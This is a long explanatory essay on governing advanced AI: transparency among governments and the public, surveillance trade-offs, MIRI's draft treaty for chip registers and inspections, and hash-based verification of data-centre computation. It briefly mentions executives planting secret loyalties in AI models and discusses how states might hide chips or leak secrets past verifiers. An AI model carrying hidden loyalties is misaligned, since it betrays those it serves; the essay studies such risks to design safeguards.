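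Kokotajlo used to favour secrecy. He thought openness would intensify the race, and that the best protection was for responsible people to win it. He now expects rivals to race about as hard as they can anyway, and China to find out what is happening whether or not the American public does. The Manhattan Project hid the atomic bomb from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. He also now thinks that even well-meaning winners would be tempted to abuse their position.

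He doesn't want companies to publish model weights, because terrorists could use them. He proposes that once a company's models reach a certain score, it should publish its best internal results and give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to the models it uses internally. It should also publish its case that the models are safe, and let its employees criticise that case in public without asking permission.

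A reader's reply beneath the essay denies that any of this would spread power. The reader argues that whoever chooses the goals of a vastly superhuman AI has the power. In the reader's view, the president would take control if the developers told him, and the government would subvert any democratic process they tried to set up by going to the public. Kokotajlo partly concedes this in the essay, saying that the same tiny group would still make the decisions, though more people would contribute to the debate. But the reader treats the government as a single person. On Singh's account, whether a power grab succeeds depends on whether officers and officials expect one another to resist. They can't resist something they have never heard of, though publicity alone is far from enough to make them resist.

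Kokotajlo's claim that rivals would learn little they didn't already know is less well supported. A public scoreboard would give them regular, reliable figures, while those from spies might be late or wrong. A leading developer might also want to hide how small its lead was, as Britain hid its low stocks of war material between the wars.

### The case against a system that sees everything

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial technologies) or grey (moderately harmful ones). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. One example would be a nuclear bomb that anyone could make from glass, metal and a battery. If one person in a million wanted to destroy a city whatever the penalty, the police in a world of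 eight billion people would have to stop all 8,000 of them before they acted.

Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" that could stop individuals from using a new technology to cause mass destruction. Everyone would wear a tag with cameras and microphones, AI would interpret the recordings, and officers would respond to anything suspicious. He calculates that this would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world output. States might be tempted to use other dangerous technologies, such as a weapon that gave an advantage to whoever struck first, and he names AI as one possible source of such dangers. For these he wants a form of global governance strong enough to restrain any country. He leaves open whether the world is vulnerable in these ways and whether such powers would be desirable on balance. He argues that if the world is vulnerable, these powers may be the only general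 protection, and that nobody could build them in the few days or hours that a new danger might allow.

For AI, the argument currently justifies much less than a panopticon. A state has to watch everybody only if the dangerous ingredients are as common as glass. Frontier training takes thousands of specialised chips, so inspectors can watch buildings instead of people. But Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to train a model to a given level of performance falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a training run that now needs 100,000 chips would need about 1,200 after four years and 15 after eight. Inspectors enforcing a permanent ban on reaching that level could start with a few large data centres, but would eventually have to search offices and homes.

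Critics have questioned Bostrom's premises. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* argues that few people want to cause a global catastrophe, and that we need not assume technological development will continue. But even a few such people would be dangerous if any one of them could destroy a city. The point about development matters more for AI, because an agreement that also slowed the search for cheaper training methods would keep the sites that need monitoring large and few. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* accuses Bostrom of proposing the same solution for every danger. In the comments on that essay, his defenders replied that he does weigh the drawbacks of surveillance, and that vaccines or protective equipment might deal with some threats instead.

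Bostrom takes the danger of tyranny seriously. He calls a surveillance system built in advance and kept on standby "turnkey totalitarianism", because someone may activate it even if its builders never meant to. As a safeguard he suggests structured transparency, in which several independent bodies must consent before the system operates and decision-makers see only the information they legitimately need. He leaves open whether anyone could achieve this in practice. His hypothesis also doesn't specify who must be in charge. He notes that if the only goal were to prevent catastrophe, one superpower able to impose its will on everyone else would be enough.

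The economist Bryan Caplan thinks a unified world could be the greater danger. In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), he writes that brutal and oppressive governments killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century. The main totalitarian regimes did not last long, and he asks whether that was luck. His explanation, excerpted in Econlib's *What the Future Holds*, is that the Soviet Union and China became less murderous after Stalin and Mao died, so to last, a regime must control the succession. But to keep up with freer rivals, it has to expose its future leaders to the outside world, which may weaken their faith in the system. A world government would have no rivals to keep up with, so it could avoid that exposure.

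Caplan therefore fears any technology that solves the problem of succession, and any movement towards world government. AI may be such a technology. Davidson and colleagues think coup leaders could use it to preserve and pursue their goals far into the future. Safety measures could move states towards world government, and Caplan warns in Econlib (2008) that exaggerated fears of doomsday could become the excuse for it. He puts a 5 per cent chance on a totalitarian world government arising within a thousand years and lasting for a thousand or more, though he says he has never lost a night's sleep over the idea.

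In response to such fears, Hughes (2008) argues in *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks* that anarchy has risks too. To achieve stable totalitarianism, according to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a regime would have to dominate much of the world and then eliminate outside competition, internal resistance and social change. No totalitarian state has come close, though the article says there is some chance that AI and other new technology will soon make it possible. The legal scholar Ilya Somin largely agrees with Caplan, but wrote on The Volokh Conspiracy that global totalitarianism within a century or two would be far less than 50 per cent likely even if a world government existed. Somin's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government*, published by the Cato Institute, adds that people harmed by a world government's policies would have nowhere to go.

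None of these probabilities is based on data, and Caplan's predates modern AI by many years. His account of why tyrannies end is more useful, because it identifies something an AI agreement ought to preserve, a place outside any one authority's control. An agreement between the United States and China would leave two rival governments in place, which is well short of a world government. But if those two controlled all the advanced chips, no third country could develop an alternative.

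### Who sees whom

People who argue about transparency often have different kinds in mind. Coe and Vaynman mean governments seeing what other governments are doing, Bostrom's panopticon lets governments see what citizens are doing, and Kokotajlo wants the public to see what governments and companies are doing.

| Who sees whom | What it can prevent | What it can make easier |
|---|---|---|
| Governments see each other | Secret violations of an agreement | Espionage and military planning |
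| Governments see citizens | Misuse of AI by individuals | Persecution of opponents |
| The public sees governments and companies | A hidden build-up of power | Copying by rivals and criminals |

A country can have one kind of transparency without the others. Stalin, for example, knew more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did. A single device can also provide two kinds at once. One that shows a foreign inspector what a data centre is computing might also let the home government read users' messages.

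Transparency is hardest to get right when a government wants to see inside its own AI companies. Officials need that access to catch a company executive who is planting secret loyalties in AI models, but it could also help a president who wants the most powerful models for himself. Davidson and colleagues propose informing the legislature and outside auditors along with the executive branch, so that the president is never the only one with the information.

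### Three tests for any design

The first test of a transparency design is whether each kind of information reaches the rival state, the home government, the legislature and the public, and how soon. A design fails if the only people who know about a dangerous project are those who could misuse it, or if others find out too late to act. A secret national project fails this test, and Kokotajlo's proposals are meant to prevent such failures.

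Another test is who can stop the work. Somebody has to be able to halt a violation, but an office that could halt everyone else's AI and exempt its own would soon be more powerful than anyone else. Bostrom's rule that several independent bodies must consent to a shutdown reduces this danger, but one of them could block a shutdown that is badly needed. Kokotajlo's proposals do little on this point, since outsiders could criticise a project but not stop it.

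The last test is whether someone independent of the leading project could match its AI if a small group captured it, before the group's advantage became permanent. Davidson told AXRP that a carefully designed central project might be safer than today's lightly regulated companies, but that several regulated and transparent projects would probably be safer still. Hadshar prefers a model based on Intelsat, the organisation set up to run communications satellites, in which an international body would contract with several competing developers. But a state that could catch up with a cheat within months could also break the agreement itself that quickly. If an agreement leaves several parties able to catch up, they need to be able to detect a violation before the violator could benefit from it.

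## Counting chips and inspecting data centres

A secret AI project needs chips, so it would be hard to hide if states knew where almost every AI chip was. To track the chips, governments first declare the factories that make them and how many chips those factories produce. Inspectors then follow the chips to registered sites and visit those sites. Finally, the parties check that the number of chips produced matches the number at the sites.

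The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, has turned these steps into treaty language. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would limit the compute used for training and the number of chips anyone may keep undeclared.

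| Activity | Threshold | Rule above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | 10^22 operations | Report it first; American and Chinese inspectors must both approve |
| Training a new model | 10^24 operations | Banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty | 10^23 operations | Banned |
| Keeping chips together or networked | 16 H100-equivalents | Only at a declared, monitored site |

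People could keep running existing models, including the 50 to 100 that had already passed 10^24 operations by mid-2025. But the ban on new training is severe, starting at about a third of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025. Scher and colleagues set the threshold there because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, and because better methods get more out of the same compute every year.

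The limit on chips follows from the limits on training. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, could reach 10^22 operations in 7.3 days if they ran at half their theoretical speed. They would need two years to reach 10^24. An undeclared cluster of that size could run small experiments but would be very slow to break the ban. A run of 10^26 operations would take about two centuries at the same rate, which is why some critics think the limit is needlessly strict. It looks less strict if training methods keep improving. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about seven.

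### From the factory to the register

Newly made chips are the easiest to count. Two or three companies dominate the production of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need in large amounts, and probably only two or three plants can run the TSMC process used to make most of the main processors. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would monitor both kinds of factory, and then the packaging, testing and assembly of the finished servers. They would also have to track rejected chips, since a chip reported as scrap may still work. Any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

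The United States would have to let Chinese inspectors into this supply chain, and China would have to open its own, smaller one. Taiwan's disputed status would complicate inspections, because TSMC makes most of the chips there. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but admits International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors under an arrangement with the agency and the United States.

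Each state would have 120 days to gather its larger clusters into declared sites and send the coalition's technical body a register of them. The register would list the chips' location, type, number and serial numbers, and how they are connected. The state would update it at least every 90 days. Before moving chips, the state would have to give 14 days' notice and get the body's approval. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors had certified their destruction.

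The last step is to check that the totals add up. Suppose a country registers 1,000,000 chips in January. During the year it takes delivery of 400,000 new ones, exports 50,000 and destroys 30,000 in front of inspectors. In December it should have 1,320,000. If the register shows 1,312,000, then 8,000 chips are missing. If those are H100s, they are roughly enough to have trained GPT-4 in three months. The country has to find the cause, which may be a clerical error.

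Inspectors can test a register by checking a random sample of the listed chips. If 1 per cent of the listed chips are missing or fake, a random check of 300 serial numbers has about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.99^300) of finding at least one of them. But the check only covers listed chips, so it will miss any that a state hid before the first register was drawn up, and those chips will never cause a discrepancy in later registers.

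The opening count is therefore the weakest part of the system. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's legal purchases from foreign suppliers at a little over 460,000 H100-equivalents. Its analysts trust this figure more than any of their others because the sellers are public companies that disclose their sales in filings. Even so, their 90 per cent range runs from 395,000 to 570,000. Governments could get a more accurate count by requiring owners to report their chips, reading distributors' sales records and interviewing the technicians who build data centres. But most of these powers belong to the government of the country where the chips are, and that government may be the one cheating.

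### Satellites, inspectors and signals

Other states can look for undeclared sites from outside. Scher and colleagues think a data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents is hard to hide because of its footprint and power consumption, and that intelligence services can probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and below 100 they expect the search to be very difficult. Much of the difference comes from electricity use. If each H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its server and cooling, 100,000 of them use 140 megawatts, as much as a city, while 1,000 use 1.4 megawatts, less than many ordinary factories. Newer chips do more work per watt, so the same computing power becomes harder to detect each year.

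States can use satellites and power readings without anyone's consent, but these methods miss a lot. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes a dataset of more than 500 large AI systems, compiled from public information, and estimates that it covers only 10 to 20 per cent of existing systems. Intelligence agencies can certainly do better, but nobody outside them knows by how much.

Inspectors on site can get much firmer evidence, and states could send them almost immediately because the work needs no new technology. MIRI's *Summary* of the verification report by Scher and Thiergart compares these visits with inspections under the START nuclear treaties. The inspectors would count chips, examine them for tampering and install cameras to confirm that none left the building. Scher and colleagues propose that every declared cluster be within 12 hours of an international airport. The technical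 body could also order a state to move its chips into fewer buildings if there were too many buildings to monitor.

Inspection at this level exposes little about AI research, but a rival could use the register to find targets. Scher and colleagues see this as an advantage, and want chips gathered in known places partly so that other states could disable them if a government broke the treaty. A government that fears an unprovoked attack will disagree, and may ask for the locations to be kept confidential, as the START I parties did when they exchanged the coordinates of their missile sites under a classified agreement. For large computers owned by armed forces and intelligence agencies, Scher and colleagues' draft treaty allows more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors, though they admit that unequal treatment could make the treaty look unfair.

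A chip could also report its own location. A server sends it a message, and the chip signs a reply with a private key, a secret number stored inside it. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives after a time t, the chip can be no further away than

d = ct/2,

where c is the speed of light. A reply within 10 milliseconds places the chip within 1,500 kilometres of the server, and replies to several servers narrow the area. A slow reply proves very little, because networks are often slow, so the chip may be close to the server or on another continent.

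Location attestation, as this is called, suits a wary state because it needs no visitors and reveals only a rough position. But Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracts a chip's private key can answer for the chip from somewhere else, and today's chips aren't built to resist a government that tries to extract it. Owners of older chips can also decline to install the software. The MIRI draft cites an estimate of two to five years to develop on-chip controls that could withstand covert tampering by a capable state. It also estimates that engineers could retrofit existing chips in one to two years, but only if inspectors already knew where the chips were. So attestation could eventually replace many visits, but it can't produce the first register of chips.

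### Why follow chips instead of searching for buildings

Scher and Thiergart would put most of the effort into tracking chips through the supply chain and less into searching for secret data centres. One reason is that developers are learning to spread a training run over many sites, so a cheat no longer needs a single enormous building, and inspecting only the largest sites would encourage cheats to use small ones. Covert sites may also be hard to detect, judging by the figures above, whereas almost all advanced chips pass through a few factories. Chips are also more closely tied to the treaty's subject than buildings are. Many data centres have nothing to do with AI, so searching for buildings would waste inspectors' time and intrude on owners needlessly.

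The argument is strong for chips not yet made, but less so for those already sold. American export controls, which were meant to keep the best chips out of China, have partially tested it. In April 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about 3 per cent of the world's stock, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) had earlier estimated around 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, also with a very wide range. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, used procurement records and trade data to identify several routes by which restricted chips were probably still reaching Chinese buyers.

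In one case the search for buildings seems to have worked better. Fortune's *How one AI company is helping businesses navigate Trump's new tariff chaos* (2026) relays a report that American officials believed the Chinese company DeepSeek had a data centre in Inner Mongolia full of restricted Nvidia chips, but were unsure how it had obtained them. If the officials were right, they had found the site after losing track of the chips.

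Tracking chips is harder under export controls than it would be under a treaty, since the United States had no inspectors in China and no Chinese register to compare with its sales records. But a state that set out to deceive its treaty partners would have far more resources than a smuggler. Scher and Thiergart accept that inspectors should watch both chips and buildings. That seems right, because a chip missing from the records still has to be kept somewhere and use electricity.

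### How much would stay hidden

The AI Futures Project's scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, depends on keeping the amount of hidden compute small. According to a summary by Rodriguez and Cox of an interview with Kokotajlo, about 99 per cent of the compute that matters for AI is in large data centres that states could declare. A supplement to the scenario, quoted in the discussion beneath *Additional research for Plan A*, estimates with 80 per cent confidence that China could conceal between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute before the United States had unambiguous evidence of a violation. The estimate assumes that China started diverting chips a year before the deal and that the United States carried out its checks competently.

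So 0.1 per cent is the optimistic end of the range. The median in the same discussion is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 0.75 per cent of the about 200 million that the scenario has in the world at the start of 2029. This median doesn't account for the chance that the United States would discover the project later. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text, uses a more cautious figure in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), where inspectors miss 1.5 per cent of existing chips.

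MIRI's researchers also expect some chips to escape monitoring, and one of them has guessed that the total would be between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents. If a state could gather 10,000 H100s in one network and run them at half speed, they would perform about 10^19 operations a second and pass the limit of 10^24 operations in MIRI's own treaty in 28 hours. With 500,000, it could pass 10^26 in less than three days. Counting chips is therefore not enough to enforce the training limits.

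In response to the objection that states would cheat, the MIRI team points to several obstacles that would work together. Hidden chips wear out, and monitored factories would not replace them. A covert project would also need experts, and Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute. Governments could interview these people, protect whistleblowers and watch for experts who disappeared from public work. The draft also bans research into better training methods, so that a small stock of chips doesn't become more dangerous each year. Each side would keep its own spies and satellites, and could request a challenge inspection of a suspicious site.

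These measures would make a large secret project risky for the state that ran it. But the draft requires an Executive Council to approve challenge inspections. The council at first consists of the United States and China, and its general rule is to act only by consensus. If that rule applies to challenge inspections, either government could veto an inspection of itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the accused state can dispute the boundary of a challenge inspection but has to let the team in.

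MIRI and the AI Futures Project also disagree about what makes hidden chips dangerous. Scher and colleagues at MIRI worry about the absolute number, because they want nobody to build superintelligence and a large enough hidden cluster might make it possible. The AI Futures Project worries more about the number of hidden chips relative to monitored ones. In its plan the monitored companies keep adding chips, so a secret project with less than a hundredth of the world's compute falls further behind them. The plan restrains new algorithms much more than new chips, because a spy can steal an algorithm but not a data centre. According to Alexander, the group calculates that a project with 1.5 per cent of the compute would need more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself.

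The ratio is a good measure if the danger is that a cheat overtakes everyone else, but it is less reassuring if even a lagging secret project could build something catastrophic. The ten-year figure is also far from certain. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a mostly favourable review, notes that the argument depends on plausible but uncertain guesses about how much compute a covert project would need.

### Phones and laptops

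Chip accounting can work only if governments cannot train a frontier model on ordinary devices. In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that such training would take 5 to 10 per cent of all the phones and computers in the world. Small chips have little memory and slow connections between them, so a thousand of them do far less than their combined speed suggests. Alexander thinks China might just be able to use that many devices, but not in secret.

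This estimate is for a frontier model. If the number of devices scales in proportion, a run a hundred times smaller would need 0.05 to 0.1 per cent of the world's devices, which is still millions but might be possible to conceal. MIRI's ban starts at about that level, so the estimate is less reassuring for MIRI than for the AI Futures Project. Alexander adds that the largest training run spread over scattered locations has reached only about 0.1 per cent of frontier scale, and that it used specialised AI chips. If frontier scale is between 10^26 and 10^27 operations, that run was already within a factor of ten of MIRI's limit. The more immediate danger is therefore small groups of AI chips working together over the internet. The draft forbids owners to network undeclared chips beyond the 16-chip limit, but that rule would be hard to enforce.

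Consumer devices could matter more later. The AI Futures Project suggests that if their production were on course to reach about twice the present level, governments should cap it with tradable permits or require designs that can't train AI. Alexander expects that point to come in the mid-2030s at current growth rates. Both measures would give governments a say over machines that people own and use at home, though neither involves searching anyone's laptop. One reader of the blog would accept chip rules only if they exempted anything that runs from a household socket.

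### Medicines, licences and who gains power

In reply to critics who called Plan A's chip rules a global panopticon, Alexander says the United States already regulates some medicines in much the same way. Both the factories that make Xanax, an anxiety drug, and the pharmacies that buy from them register with the government and admit inspectors. Pharmacists record each sale in a database that doctors across the state can consult. A month's supply still costs about $14, and most people never notice the system. He guesses that similar rules would take the chip industry from an average regulatory burden to one of the heaviest and raise prices by perhaps a few per cent.

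A chip register would intrude less on privacy than the medicine database does. The medicine database contains patients' names, while a register of clusters worth half a million dollars or more would name almost entirely companies, universities and government bodies, and would not record what anyone asked an AI. Scher and colleagues also propose that governments make reasonable efforts to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent, which could include purchases by a few wealthy individuals.

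Alexander also argues that Americans accepted stricter chip controls without noticing. He lists rules that the Trump administration introduced in January 2026. By his account, chipmakers must:

- verify who their customers are, and show that those customers verify their own;
- certify that customers have promised not to disclose the weights of models trained on the chips without informing the US government;
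- certify the physical security of the places where their customers' customers keep the chips;
- send chips to an independent laboratory, which confirms that they are no more powerful than reported.

These rules are a limited precedent for a national register. Alexander himself describes them as part of a scheme to sell certain chips to China. The administration had opened a licensing route for one of those chips, Nvidia's H200, the previous December, according to Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. A company that wants permission to export to a rival can decide whether to accept the conditions, but a national register would bind every owner of a large cluster, including those who never sell anything abroad. The rules do suggest that chipmakers can be made to look beyond their immediate customers, which a register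 would require.

The comparison with medicines is least helpful on power. Whoever licenses AI chips decides who can build advanced AI, whereas controlling the supply of Xanax would not let anyone dominate a country. Alexander, a psychiatrist, mentions that controlled medicines sometimes run short. AI chips could too, because the MIRI draft would let the Executive Council cap the world's annual output, and the largest companies would be best placed to obtain them in a shortage. The US and Chinese governments would both have to approve exports of chip-making equipment, even to countries that had joined the treaty, so they could keep every other country dependent on them.

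Small owners would also lose some independence. A company or university with 20 H100s might have to move them to a larger data centre and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues consider this a light burden because so many firms already rent computing in the cloud. But the owners would then depend on the data centre's operator, who could raise the price or cut the connection. One of Alexander's readers fears that the rules favoured on Astral Codex Ten would speed up a trend towards people owning only enough hardware to use somebody else's computers.

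Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse centralised chips and monitoring. They reply that without a treaty, between one and ten people might end up controlling superintelligence, which would be far worse. That is a reason to prefer their treaty to an unrestrained race, but it doesn't justify every power in the draft. States could count chips just as accurately while guaranteeing other countries a share of them. The AI Futures Project proposes something like this, and expects that by 2035 its plan would leave about ten companies, in three to six countries, with at least a quarter of the leader's compute. If the wrong people took control of one company, others could still match its AI.

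The parties could also go beyond what they need to tell each other and publish national chip totals, the largest owners and the number of missing chips. Legislators and the public could then see whether compute was becoming concentrated, without the figures revealing the exact location of any data centre. Under the MIRI draft, the detailed register goes to the coalition's technical body, whose head the United States and China appoint. Under Plan A, data centres that train AI would enter basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, in a public database.

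### What registered chips are doing

Even a complete and honest register would not show whether the chips were doing permitted work. Cheating at registered sites could involve far more compute than a state could hide elsewhere. If a country registered 99 per cent of its chips and used a tenth of those for a banned project, the project would have about ten times as much compute as all the country's hidden chips.

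The MIRI draft would require operators to switch off any chips whose use inspectors could not verify, and inspectors would keep checking that the chips stayed off. This works with today's technology, but it wastes the chips and gives a lot of power to whoever can order the shutdown. States that want to keep their data centres running will need to provide evidence of what the chips compute, which is much harder to do without revealing secrets.

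## Checking what chips compute without handing over the content

A state could prove what its registered chips compute by giving its rival a copy of everything that enters and leaves its data centres. That copy would include model weights, unpublished methods and private conversations, so no government is likely to agree to share it. Engineers are looking for ways to let the rival check the records without reading them. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from MIRI, describes a system that states could add to existing data centres. Cankaya asks outside experts to find mistakes in the draft.

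The draft assumes that the prover is a government colluding with all its companies to run forbidden work, and that the verifier is a government trying to steal their models, code and data. But it also assumes that each would do this only in secret. That makes defence easier, because a state that needs to look compliant fails as soon as the other side notices an attempt, so it can't keep trying as an open cheat could.

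### One request, from the cable to the verdict

Suppose a customer asks a chatbot to summarise a contract. The request enters the data centre along an optical fibre, and the summary leaves by the same route. A network tap copies both, along with everything else on the fibre, such as file transfers, engineers' log-ins and other customers' requests. The tap cuts this stream into pieces and computes a short fingerprint of each, called a hash, but has no software for interpreting the content. The same piece always gives the same hash, and changing one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody can reconstruct the text from the hash.

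The verifier receives only the hashes, and the prover keeps the records. The hashes act as commitments because a record that the prover alters later will no longer match its hash. The prover also logs what each stretch of traffic was, for example that certain hashes cover the answer to a certain request.

Weeks later, the verifier picks some hashes at random, and one of them belongs to the contract summary. The prover has to enter the matching record into a sealed facility inside its own data centre. Computers there hash the record again and compare the result with the commitment. Then they re-execute the computation by giving the contract to the model that the prover says it used, and compare the new summary with the recorded one. They also check that the job followed the treaty's rules, for example that the model is on an approved list. If these checks pass, the facility signals this by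 releasing only the hashes that the verifier asked about.

The verifier can make these checks long after the computation, using better software than existed at the time. A state that cheats today would have to guess what inspection software will be able to find in several years.

A check can also fail. If the record is missing or doesn't match its hash, the prover has failed outright. If the new summary differs from the recorded one, the prover may have lied about the model, or a cosmic ray may have changed a bit in a chip's memory. The states can't treat every fault as a violation without soon wrecking the agreement, but if they excused them all, cheats could pass off violations as errors. Cankaya cites the mistaken belief that Iraq had banned weapons as a warning against acting on ambiguous signs. The draft calls for the two states to measure normal error rates in advance and to agree on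 a series of increasingly intrusive enquiries that ends in a finding of error or malice. It leaves others to work out what those enquiries would involve, which may be harder to negotiate than the hardware.

### Why no chip needs the trust of both sides

Britain and Norway tried to build one box that both countries could trust to examine a warhead. That is much harder with the complex chips that AI requires. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by altering the chemical treatment of its silicon. This adds no components and is nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. According to Cankaya, three decades of work on nuclear verification produced only very simple electronics that both sides could trust. The draft recommends that the field largely stop trying to build jointly trusted electronics. Instead, each side would bring its own computers, and both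 would watch the cables between them.

The main component both sides have to trust is an optical splitter, which is made of glass fibres fused together so that light entering through one leaves through two. It contains no logic that anyone could sabotage, and either side can examine it under a microscope.

At the tap, the verifier's device computes the hashes and sends them out. A splitter gives the prover a copy of the signal. The prover has the original traffic, so it can compute the hashes itself and confirm that the device sent nothing else. The device might still hide a message in the timing or brightness of the light. To prevent this, a relay owned by the prover receives the signal and resends it with fresh timing. The verifier has no reason to trust that relay, so another splitter returns a copy of the relay's output to the verifier's device, which confirms that the hashes are unchanged.

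Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, apply this method at the edge of a data centre. Their Oxford design places a gateway on every cable that connects the data centre to the outside world. An operator could hide information in the fields of network messages that may contain arbitrary numbers, so the gateway overwrites those fields with random numbers. If either state chose the random numbers alone, it could hide information in them, so the two states generate them together. Each commits to a number, both reveal their numbers, and the gateway combines them by writing a 1 wherever the two differ and a 0 wherever they match. For example, 1011 and 0110 give 1101. Neither state can steer the result, because each has to commit before it knows the other's number.

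The content behind a commitment also has to be hard to guess. Chatbots produce text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and a model typically chooses from about 200,000 of them. If the gateway hashed each token separately, the verifier could hash all 200,000 and see which one matched. Cankaya and colleagues propose hashing at least ten tokens together. They assume that about 1,000 tokens are plausible at each step, so ten tokens could form 10^30 sequences. A machine that tried 200 trillion sequences a second would need about 160 million years to try them all.

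The sealed facility also contains at least three sets of computers, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. All three receive the same records, and nothing leaves the facility unless their answers are identical. The verifier's computers would not approve a violation, and if their output contained a secret, it would differ from the output of the prover's computers and the facility would block it. A blocked answer could still give the verifier one bit of information, so the states would have to agree on how many unexplained faults to tolerate. The three sets also need different parts and software, because a flaw common to all of them would defeat the comparison.

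Re-executing a large model takes powerful chips, and these are too complex for even one government to vouch for. Cankaya proposes controlling them with a small, simple device. It gives the powerful chip the inputs but withholds the answer the prover recorded. A sabotaged chip can't fake a match with an answer it has never received, so it has to do the computation.

All this fails if the prover has another way to communicate with its machines. Cameras, radio sensors and guards would have to confirm that every signal passes through a tap. The system therefore relies on physical security instead of trust in chips. Both sides know how to inspect physical security, but it needs constant attention.

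### Where to put the sealed facility

The checking could also happen at one shared site. Harack and colleagues propose combining simple verification hardware in ordinary data centres with a data centre that both sides have checked, which could process confidential records without exposing them. They consider putting this shared data centre on neutral ground. They think a few years of serious effort could make rules about computation in data centres verifiable this way, even if intelligence agencies and armed forces used the same data centres for secret work.

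Cankaya leans towards a facility inside each data centre, possibly as small as three server racks, because confidential records would then never leave the site, even in encrypted form. But each extra facility is another place where secrets might be leaked, and a state can guard one site more closely than fifty. A shared site, though, would receive records from many companies and at least two governments, which would make it an exceptionally valuable target for spies.

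A single checking facility would also concentrate power. Under MIRI's rule that unverifiable chips must stay off, whoever could close that facility could halt everyone's AI. Separate facilities would avoid this danger, so they seem the better choice if guards can protect them.

### How many records to check

Re-executing everything would need about as much compute as the original work. Random sampling makes the task manageable. If a share p of the records is illicit and the verifier checks n of them, each check has a chance of 1 − p of landing on an innocent record. The chance that at least one lands on a violation is

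detection chance = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

When one record in a thousand is illicit (p = 0.001), the formula gives these results:

| Records checked | Chance of finding a violation |
|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% |

The formula doesn't include the total number of records. Cankaya considers a fleet of 200,000 chips that answers about 17 billion requests a day. Checking 3,000 of those requests means checking one in almost six million. A verifier that checks 1,000 records a day has a 63 per cent chance of finding a violation on the first day and a 99.9 per cent chance within a week.

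Even a small percentage of requests could allow a lot of undetected cheating. One thousandth of 17 billion requests a day is 17 million, which might be enough for a serious violation. It helps to use the formula the other way round, with p as the chance that the verifier checks any given computation and n as the number of illicit ones. If the sealed facility has 1 per cent as much compute as the data centre and re-executes work at a tenth of the normal efficiency, it can check one computation in a thousand. A state that ran 1,000 illicit computations would then face a 63 per cent chance of detection, and one that ran 3,000 would face a 95 per cent chance.

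Those 3,000 jobs would achieve very little if each were no larger than an ordinary request. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token needs roughly 2 × 10^15 operations to process 10,000 tokens. Three thousand such jobs total 6 × 10^18 operations, less than a hundred-thousandth of the 10^24 at which MIRI's draft bans training. The rules would need to cap the size of a single computation, because otherwise a cheat could put a great deal of work into one record. The formula also assumes that a check always detects a violation. If it did so only half the time, the verifier would need about twice as many checks.

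### What could still leak

The prover fears most that the verifier's equipment will leak its secrets. How long a leak takes depends on the size of the secret and the speed of transmission. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills 10^12 bytes. Sending it would take about 28 hours at 10 megabytes a second, but about 250 years at one kilobit a second. Even if the weights were compressed to a hundredth of their size, sending them at the slower rate would take about two and a half years.

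Cankaya thinks engineers can use shielding and jamming to keep hidden channels, such as radio signals or signals along power lines, below a few kilobits a second. Eliminating them would be much harder. Channels that slow hardly matter for model weights, because a thief would need years of uninterrupted leakage to copy them.

Algorithmic secrets are much smaller than model weights. A 3,000-character page, or about 24,000 bits, might describe a valuable training method. It would leak in 24 seconds at one kilobit a second, and in less than seven hours at one bit a second. A private conversation can be just as short. Limiting how fast data can leave therefore protects weights but not these shorter secrets, and Cankaya accepts almost no leakage from the sealed facility to the verifier. Under the AI Futures Project's Plan A, most training methods would be published, so a leak would matter less,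 but a state that wanted to keep its methods secret would depend on the comparison of outputs and on the guards.

The verifier worries that the prover will hide information in traffic that looks innocent. Cankaya and colleagues consider model-generated text the largest remaining gap in their design. Re-running a computation often gives slightly different results, and a checker that tolerates accidental differences may also tolerate deliberate ones.

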